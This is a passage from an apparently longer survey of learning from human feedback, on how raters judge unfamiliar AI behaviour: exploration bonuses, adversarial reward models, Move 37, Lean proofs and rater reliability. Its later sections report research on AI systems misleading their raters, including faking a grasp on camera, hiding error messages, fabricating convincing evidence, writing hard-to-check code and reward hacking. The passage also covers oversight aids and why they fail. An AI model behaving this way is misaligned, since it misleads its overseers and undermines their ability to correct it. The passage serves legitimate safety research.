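Because a program checked the answers, unfamiliar ones were no harder to judge. The experiment therefore shows that rare responses can be worth finding when the judge can recognise the good ones, which human raters may not always be able to do.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the comparisons collected so far. They represent each pair of responses by a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' features, and summarise all past pairs in a matrix V. The bonus depends on

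$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

where γ sets its overall size. If all pairs differed along a single direction by one unit, b would be proportional to 1/√(1 + n) after n comparisons. It would fall to half its initial size after 3 comparisons and to a tenth after 99. A pair that differs in some new way still gets the full amount.

On a general set of prompts, this method won 92.8% of comparisons with the starting model, while training without a bonus won 91.2%. Doubling the recommended bonus lowered the method's win rate to 89.6%, so too much exploration was worse than using no bonus. The preferences were again simulated.

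To save computation, both groups calculate their bonuses on responses that a model has already written. The bonuses can make the policy favour familiar text less, but they don't direct it towards any particular unfamiliar response, which it still has to produce by chance.

### A bonus that leads to useless comparisons

Even a bonus that favours the right responses can waste labels, because raters compare responses in pairs. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this with an example of three responses, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. The program measures its uncertainty relative to a fixed benchmark, here A, which no rater has seen yet.

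1. The program doesn't know how B and C compare with A, so both get a bonus.
2. The policy now favours B and C, and the program draws both responses for the next query from this policy.
3. The rater compares B with C. The answer reveals nothing about A, so the uncertainty and the bonus remain, and the program returns to step 2.

Li and Yan proved that the method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) can get stuck like this. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains at least 0.5 below the best achievable score, counting the penalty for straying, for up to

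$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the program considers possible and β is the strength of the penalty. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds to choose among three responses.

Comparing each new response with one from the starting model is an obvious remedy, but it fails when the starting model is poor, because the new response wins almost every time and the rater never helps the program decide between two good new responses. Li and Yan suggest comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the standard rises during training. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only for a simplified problem with a fixed list of responses and no prompts.

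Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the starting model is a poor source of responses to compare against. The final average reward was 0.21 when the current policy generated both responses, but −2.63 when the previous policy generated one and the starting model generated the other.

### Adding uncertainty or subtracting it

A program that knows how uncertain a reward is can also use that knowledge to avoid unfamiliar responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the optimistic and the cautious approach are mirror images. If the belief about a response's reward is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the policy should train on

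$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The plus sign comes from treating the reward as unknown and averaging over the possibilities in a particular way. The minus sign comes from imagining an opponent who picks the true reward to hurt the policy but is penalized for moving far from the current belief.

Suppose a familiar response is known to be worth 0.7, while an unfamiliar one has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If β is 0.1, the adjustment is the variance divided by 2β, or 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. An optimistic program values the unfamiliar response at 0.8 and tries it, while a cautious one values it at 0.4 and does not. If β were 0.01, the adjustment would be 2 and the cautious value would be −1.4. Hahami and colleagues warn that for small β the formula can give a value below the lowest prediction of any reward model in an ensemble, which no belief based on that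 ensemble could justify.

Caution can prevent a lot of harm when nobody will check the result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a policy that ignores the uncertainty of its reward estimates has a 39% chance of doing worse than a policy that picks at random. Taking the uncertainty into account reduces that chance to 0.15%.

Whether to score an unfamiliar response optimistically or cautiously depends largely on whether a rater will see it. If a rater will, overestimating a bad response uses up one label, and that label corrects the mistake. Once data collection is over, the mistake reaches users instead. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* therefore uses optimism while labels are still coming in and caution when the data are fixed.

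### Labelling responses as inferior without asking

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went further than caution and turned the presumption that such responses are bad into training data. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to find responses that a reward model overrates. The search maximises

$$R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(y) > T$$

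R₁ is the reward model under test, R₂ is another reward model, and T is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8 to 12 for λ, so the search mainly targets responses that R₂ scores very low and R₁ scores above T.

The program keeps only the responses for which this difference is far outside its normal range. It pairs each one with an ordinary response that R₁ scored above average, and records the ordinary one as preferred. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found anything.

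No person labels these pairs, but Bukharin and colleagues had four people judge a sample of 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models, without telling them where the responses came from. The annotators found the discovered response worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs for the three models. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the discovered response or saw no clear difference, so the automatic label would have lacked human support in about one pair in six for the second model and one in five for the third.

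Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, but their best performance was only slightly higher than before. The method took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse. It also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the responses found by the search. They concluded that a program should treat only extreme disagreement as a warning, and that penalizing all uncertainty, as the cautious formula above does, mostly adds noise. Hahami and colleagues likewise accept that such a penalty is useful only if the estimated variance matches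 the reward model's actual uncertainty.

The −0.70 is weaker evidence against unfamiliar responses than it seems. The search selects responses that R₂ scores very low, so the correlation may show only that R₂ is usually right when it gives a very low score. An unfamiliar response that nobody has judged, and that no reward model scores very low, might not be bad.

### The case for asking

An unfamiliar response with a high score is generally suspect because a program that picks the highest scores also picks the largest overestimates, as with the estimated-optimal trajectory. Presuming that such responses are bad is therefore often right, and it takes none of the raters' time.

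But Adv-RM's search cannot determine which of its two reward models is wrong. If R₁ correctly gives a high score to a new and better kind of answer, and R₂ gives it a very low score because its training data contained nothing similar, the response meets every condition for the "inferior" label. The next reward model then learns to reject a real improvement. As with other underestimates, on-policy feedback is unlikely to correct this error.

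Whether asking is better depends on the raters. Suppose a search finds 1,000 unfamiliar responses, 800 worse than the ordinary alternative and 200 better.

| Method | Correct labels | Improvements recognised | Bad responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume all of them bad | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask raters who are right 75% of the time | 750 | 150 | 200 |
| Ask raters who are right 95% of the time | 950 | 190 | 40 |

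Asking the weaker raters produces fewer correct labels than presuming unfamiliar responses bad, and these raters approve more bad responses than good ones. Asking could still be the better choice if an improvement is valuable and later feedback can catch the bad responses, but it would be worse if one approved response could do serious harm. Asking also has no benefit if the raters underrate whatever is unfamiliar, as the reward model does and as the Go experts did when they first saw AlphaGo's move.

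The labels need not cost much. Assuming one minute per pair, a person could judge Adv-RM's 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours, which may not cost more than the 448 additional GPU-hours the method used. But a minute would be far too short for long answers on technical subjects.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle course, in which a reward model compares pairs of responses and estimates how far each pair is from its training data. If that distance is above a threshold, the program passes the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it answers. The reward model still judges familiar pairs that are hard to decide between, since even a better judge may be unable to settle a real difference in taste.

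On a benchmark of deliberately difficult pairs, the reward model was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%. The effect on the trained policies was smaller. On one set of hard prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% with random referrals and 29.8% when the program referred the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that people could judge the most uncertain pairs instead, which would also extend the human data to responses it doesn't yet cover.

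### An experiment that could settle it

None of these researchers tested asking and presuming on the same unfamiliar responses. The following experiment would:

1. Take problems with answers that a program can check but that the starting model rarely solves, like the 12,000 mathematics problems that Li and colleagues used.
2. Search for unfamiliar responses that one reward model scores highly. Make sure that the collection contains both correct and incorrect ones, and keep the checker's verdicts hidden from the raters and the learner.
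3. Train three reward models on the same human comparisons plus some additional data. One gets the unfamiliar responses with an automatic "inferior" label, and one gets them with labels from people. Another gets the same number of additional human labels, but on informative pairs of ordinary responses.
4. Train a policy on each reward model, and use the checker to track how many problems it really solves.

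The reward model trained on additional ordinary labels is included to test whether the raters' time would have been better spent on those labels. If presuming unfamiliar responses bad is too harsh, the policy trained that way should train stably but level off early, and its reward model should rank many correct but unusual solutions below familiar kinds of wrong ones. If the raters are too lenient, the policy trained on their labels should improve at first and then get worse as it learns to write whatever fooled them.

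The experiment should vary the raters' ability and how much time they have, because the result could easily reverse between a mathematician with an hour and a contractor with a minute. No program can check essays or advice, so a panel of experts would have to replace the program, and they might have the same difficulty with unfamiliar responses as the raters.

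## Whether people can judge what they cannot do

Asking about unfamiliar behaviour helps only if raters can tell good from bad when they see it, and much of that behaviour will be beyond their own abilities. In 2018, Leike and colleagues based their research programme partly on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". The argument from this assumption is:

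1. People can recognise good results that they could not produce.
2. A learner can train on their judgements until it produces results that they recognise as good.
3. The learner can therefore become better at the task than the people who judged it.

"Easier" can mean that evaluating behaviour takes less work or fewer insights than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception to the assumption that evaluating is easier, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct already knows the answer. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

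The assumption applies only to judging outcomes. To act well, an agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a good result, such as which moves won a game of Go. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. A demonstrator has to solve it, and so does a rater who judges single actions by their long-term value, but a rater who judges only the result can leave it to the agent.

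Some ways of asking about behaviour in advance give up this advantage. In decoupled approval, for example, the rater judges an action that the agent may not have taken, so there may be no outcome to look at. A generated clip can show an outcome, but only the one the dynamics model predicts.

### The backflip

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Jan Leike gave the example of a backflip. Leike could not do one, but could tell from a video whether an agent was doing one.

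Christiano and colleagues had tried this with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They answered 900 queries themselves in less than an hour, averaging under four seconds each. The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Anyone can see whether it has turned over and landed on its foot.

The raters also had to judge which of two failed attempts was closer to a backflip, because a robot that has not yet learned to jump produces no finished backflips to recognise. The second step of the argument depends on this ability. If every failure looks equally bad to the rater, the learner gets no help until it succeeds by chance, as with the labels in the apple game that counted only the moment of eating.

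People can be very good at judging partial progress. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's score with the same algorithm.

In Qbert, the agent eventually performed almost as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning when a program with access to the score answered the queries. With human answers, it never got past the first level. This suggests that the problem was in the human judgments, although Christiano and colleagues did only one run per game with human raters.

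The backflip is also weak evidence for the third step. The raters could not do a backflip themselves, but gymnasts can, and nearly everyone has seen one, so the raters knew what to look for.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its move 37 in the second game surprised everyone watching. According to a match report on the blog quest2realai (2016), one commentator called it "a very strange move" and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* adds that the commentator Michael Redmond, a top professional, thought the move had been transmitted incorrectly.

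AlphaGo won the game. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a beginner with a rulebook could have judged the outcome, while some of the world's best-qualified people misjudged Move 37. Leike and colleagues use the move as an example of the brilliant solutions they want from machine learning, and it supports the claim that a learner can surpass people by optimising for an outcome that people can recognise. But AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, not from human opinions of its moves. Raters who scored single moves at first sight would probably have taught it to avoid Move 37.

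The experts' first impressions of AlphaGo's move did not last. According to a report on cur.at, the move also puzzled Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. The raters in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per query. At that pace, Fan would have marked the move down before seeing its point. Few raters would have his experience with the program, and some would need much longer than ten seconds.

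AlphaGo's win does not prove that the move was good, either. Leike and colleagues write that the move completely turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. But Lee said he had never felt ahead, as the Future of Life Institute reported after the game, so there may have been little to turn around. AlphaGo might also have won with a more ordinary move. A later Go program, KataGo, provides better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other exchange of moves first and then the same move.

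To ask about such a move without playing it, a learner could show a rater the board and ask whether the move is good, but even an excellent rater might say no. It could instead generate the rest of the game and show who wins. The rater's job would then be trivial, but the answer would only be as good as the dynamics model's predictions of the opponent's replies. If the model predicted that the opponent would play badly, a blunder could also end in a win.

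Judging moves instead of outcomes also limits how far a learner can improve. Once two policies make moves that all look equally good to the raters, more ratings cannot show which policy is stronger, but counting the games each one wins still can.

### Proofs that no person has read

In mathematics, a program can now do much of the judging. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

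On November 20, 2026, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how well people had "digested" them. All three relied heavily on AI, and all came with Lean code:

- The Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can produce infinite speeds in finite time. This proof is written for people to read.
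- The Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can do so too, without any outside force. People can follow the general strategy of this proof, but the text still needs work.
- The generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is true. For this proof, there is only the code.

The Riemann proof has 17 million lines. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Yet a day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence that the hypothesis was proved. The statement gives four reasons:

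1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them written by third parties in other programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

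None of these people needed to be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or even follow the proof. This is very strong evidence that people can verify results they could not produce, although programs did nearly all of the verifying. Human judgement was needed for the first step, checking that the code states the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it.

The formal statement of a theorem can be easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this. But the formal statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had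 not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that this statement is right is that an AI system proved it.

A proof can also be valid but prove something other than the theorem a rater has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a rater who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude, wrongly, that Lean had checked the main theorem.

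Even a correct translation of the official problem may not be what people wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force, which the official wording of the prize problem, from 2000, allows. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the problem without a force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not be extended to that case. The proof on Tao's list, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, covers the unforced case and came two months later.

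This resembles a reward function with a loophole. The wording had been public for 26 years, but the mismatch became a controversy only when a program produced a solution that used it. Asking earlier, "Would a proof with a specially constructed force satisfy you?" might have revealed the mismatch. People could have answered without being able to construct the force, though someone would have had to think of the question.

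The written explanation also needs its own check. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its proof in Lean, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). But Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the formal proof does not match the argument in the written paper. The formal theorem is still true, but someone who reads the paper to learn why it is true is relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

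### Judging part of an answer

Software cannot check most behaviour the way it can check a formal proof. In the slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) acknowledges that some tasks are hard to evaluate, and splits the evaluation of a piece of research into smaller questions, such as whether it is novel and whether its proofs are correct.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask people an even narrower question, whether an alleged mistake in an answer is real. Few people can confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but many can check one step for an alleged mistake. The method works for tasks in which a wrong answer has a *witness*, evidence that someone can verify by looking at only a small part of the answer. A counterexample is a witness against a mathematical claim, and a failing test is one against a computer program.

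In one experiment, eight language models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and tried to find errors in the answers. Other models judged the alleged errors, and people decided the cases where these judges disagreed. The resulting ranking of the eight models correlated well with their scores on ordinary benchmarks. It also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which suggests that a judge can be much less capable than the models it judges.

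A verified witness shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong even if the search finds no witness. For the delivery robot, a frame showing a wheel on the lawn would be a witness against a route, and a rater could confirm it without knowing anything about route planning. But there may be no single frame that shows a route is needlessly slow. Marro and colleagues also note that subjective evaluations often have no witnesses.

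### Whether practice at a skill improves judgement

Research on sport has compared people who can perform a skill with people who mostly watch it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed people films of free throws that stopped at different points and asked whether the ball would go in. Elite players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than novices, and than coaches and sports journalists who had watched a great deal of basketball. The players could often tell from the thrower's body before the ball had left the hand.

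The players' advantage was in predicting where the ball would go. If the films of the free throws had run for another second or two, everyone could have seen where it went. A short generated clip may also stop before the important consequence, leaving the rater to predict it. A longer clip requires less skill from the rater but gives the dynamics model more time to go wrong.

Sometimes people have to judge the movement itself. Pizzera (2012), in *Gymnastic judges benefit from their own motor experience as gymnasts*, had 58 judges rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could do the skill rated it more accurately than those who could not. The judges were not randomly assigned to learn the skill, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as time spent around the sport. Even so, like the basketball result, this suggests that people with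 first-hand experience see more in a movement. Gymnastics still uses judges who cannot do the skill, presumably because their training is enough for many purposes.

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which is often cited on intellectual skills, tested people on humour, logic and grammar. Participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving one, so people who lack that knowledge also fail to notice their mistakes.

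Critics have offered a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose real average is 12.5, then overestimates itself by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, underestimates itself by 27.5. The weakest participants look the least self-aware, although everyone is equally ignorant of their own standing. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* that regression to the mean and a general tendency to think oneself above average account for the results. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* that on difficult tasks the best performers judged their own standing less accurately than the worst.

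These criticisms concern how people judge themselves, whereas a rater judges somebody else's work. Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning also asked participants who had scored in the top and bottom quarters to grade five other people's tests. Their grades correlated with the real scores at 0.66 for the top quarter and 0.37 for the bottom quarter. The critics' argument does not explain this difference, because the participants were not grading themselves.

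But grammar tests are close to the exception that Leike and colleagues made. Someone who does not know which of two forms is correct can neither choose the right one nor recognise it, so performing and judging are almost the same task. A backflip is different, because recognising one does not require the strength and coordination needed to do one. A person's performance is therefore a better guide to their judgement when both depend on the same knowledge, as they often do when people rate a language model's legal or medical advice.

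### How reliable a rater has to be

A rater who is sometimes wrong can still be useful, and the example of the delivery robot's three routes makes it possible to calculate how often the rater has to be right. Route A is worth 5, and the untried route C is worth either 9 or −10, with equal odds. Suppose the rater correctly says which with probability p, whichever it is. After a favourable answer, the probability that C is good is p, so its expected value is

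$$9p - 10(1-p) = 19p - 10$$

The robot should take C only if this is more than 5, which requires p to be above 15/19, or about 0.79. The rater in the original example was right three times in four, which is just below this threshold.

If the robot always trusts the answer, it takes C half the time and A the other half. Its expected result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(19p - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5 = 9.5p - 2.5$$

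The table compares this with a robot that knows p and ignores the rater when p is too low.

| How often the rater is right | Value of C after a favourable answer | Result if the robot always trusts the answer | Result if the robot knows p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.15 | 5 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 100% | 9 | 7 | 7 |

If the rater is right 70% of the time, a robot that fully trusts the rater would do better not to ask. A robot that knows how reliable the rater is loses nothing by asking except the rater's time. In practice, the robot would have to estimate how often the rater is right, probably from behaviour that people find easy to judge. If raters are right about 95% of familiar routes but only 70% of unfamiliar ones, a robot that assumes 95% for an unfamiliar route expects 6.5 but gets 4.15.

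The required reliability also rises with the stakes. If the bad outcome is a loss of L instead of 10, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{5 + L}{9 + L}$$

For a loss of 100, the rater has to be right more than 96% of the time, and for a loss of 1,000, more than 99.6%. Asking in advance is most attractive when a mistake would be disastrous, but that is also when a favourable answer has to be most reliable before an agent acts on it.

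The accuracy a rater needs also depends on how many of the untried routes are good. If only one in ten were good, the rater would need to be correct about 97% of the time, even with the original loss of 10. A rater with 90% accuracy would approve equal numbers of good and bad routes, because the bad ones are nine times as common. A search for unusual high-scoring behaviour may well turn up mostly bad examples, so a rater who is accurate enough for ordinary comparisons may not be accurate enough for these.

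Asking more people can help. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, just below the threshold. With five raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and the robot's expected result rises to 5.45. Three raters are enough if the robot takes C only when all of them approve, which gives an expected result of 5.48. But if the raters all misunderstand an unfamiliar route in the same way, asking more of them doesn't help.

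The calculation so far has assumed that the rater is equally good at recognising good and bad routes. Suppose instead that a cautious rater rejects every bad route and half of the good ones, while a lenient rater approves every good route and half of the bad ones, so that each is right 75% of the time overall. When the cautious rater approves C, it is certainly worth 9, and a robot that follows this rater's advice gets 6 on average. When the lenient rater approves C, its expected value is only 2.67, and a robot that follows this rater's advice gets 3.25 on average.

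The first experts to see AlphaGo's Move 37 erred on the side of caution, mistaking a good move for a bad one. A learner that followed them would have missed that move but could still have played an ordinary one. A rater who approves a dangerous route because it looks fine on screen makes a worse mistake. Because the two raters are equally accurate, the robot cannot tell which of them it is asking.

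## How ratings of unfamiliar behaviour go wrong, and what helps

Ratings of unfamiliar behaviour often go wrong for the same reasons. Raters may be unable to see what matters, the consequences may be too far off for anyone to foresee, or raters may have no settled opinion about such behaviour. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better camera angle won't help a rater who has no settled opinion.

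### When the rater cannot see what matters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects, using people's comparisons of video clips. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so raters could judge depth.

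The raters answered sensibly given what they saw, and the robot didn't need a concept of deception to mislead them. Some of the movements it tried happened to look like grasps, and training made those more common. Hypothetical trajectories can mislead raters in the same way. A hand-built simulator can easily show the scene from a second angle, but a second view from a learned video model is another prediction and may also be wrong.

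*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that it hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A failure with a hidden message is worth −6, because the user will struggle to find out what went wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A rater who sees an empty log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, so they value the log at −3.

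| What the agent does | True average value | Average value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install, shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to install, hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

Training on these ratings produces an agent that hides errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. A very suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. They compare this agent to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's results, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

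They also proved that one of these two problems must occur whenever training on such ratings prefers a worse policy to the best one. The proof rests on a simple equation, in which every term is an average over a policy's trajectories:

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If a policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is really worse, they must either overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy or underestimate it less. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help.

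A program could correct for this if it knew what raters believe when they see an empty log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of them, once by luck. The correction can fail because some ratings lack the necessary information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the ratings cannot show how much the rater would mind that setting.

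Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies the task by describing a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each one is present. But nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, and the paper is theoretical.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Even when all the evidence is available, raters may not have time to go through it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a language model's answers before and after the model is trained on a reward model or another stand-in for human ratings. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide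 which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

Training the model raised people's approval rate for its answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely increased how often the answers were correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

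| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. They usually wrote three to five simple ones, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the rater wrote, but it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before.

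These effects are probably overestimated. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the training program for the reading task had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't receive the text at all. The model could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but could hardly learn to give correct ones.

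Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings with a newer language model and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely above chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human study.

Their result makes the original experiment less informative about ordinary training, but it supports the more general point that a judge who cannot look at the evidence can reward only what sounds plausible. People who rate unfamiliar behaviour are often in that position. Giving the judge the evidence may make honesty the easier way to get a high score. The new experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the judge's access to the evidence, because the language model also got the full text.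 The measurements of people remain worrying, because in the reading task people approved more than 40% of these wrong answers even before the training that Chandna and colleagues criticise.

### Helping raters check

The most direct remedy is to show raters more, but this is possible only if someone has kept the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or records of steps needed to reproduce a run released.

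A complete record may also be too long to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants had the usual record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

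The second study compared several kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who approved a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

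For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. With this interface, participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error, down from 271 with the usual record. But participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, only two more than with the usual record. When they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

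The checklist was based on the agent's account of what it had done, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to that requirement. Presenting a false account more clearly can easily make people more confident without making them more accurate.

A separate critic could look for errors that the agent's account leaves out. In an experiment by Marro and colleagues, language models looked for mistakes in one another's answers. A critic could also object that an answer was too obscure to check, and the answer lost if the judges upheld the objection. This rule might have helped with the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, because it discourages code that people can't follow.

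Leike and colleagues extended this idea in 2018 when they proposed *recursive reward modelling*. Ratings are first used to train assistants for small tasks that people can judge well. These assistants then help people judge a harder task, and the agents trained on those judgements can become assistants for even harder tasks. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and review the prose.

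The proposal extends the assumption that judging behaviour is easier than producing it, because each assistant's task must be easier to judge than the one it helps with. It also creates a risk that an assistant will learn to write critiques that only sound useful, because people train the assistants on ratings too.

Suppose a critic finds a real error in half of all wrong programs, and raters always recognise it. If the critic does equally well on convincing and unconvincing programs, the approval rate for wrong programs falls from 48% to 24%. But neither the critic nor the rater catches the errors in the wrong programs that are still approved, and further training will make such programs more common. Tests of assistants should therefore include errors that have survived training against human ratings. Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of such assistance have not included subtle,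 misleading errors, though a 2022 test of critiques by Saunders and colleagues is an exception.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of a wrong answer in the model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. It did hardly better than guessing on the models trained on ratings.

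### When the rater cannot foresee the consequences

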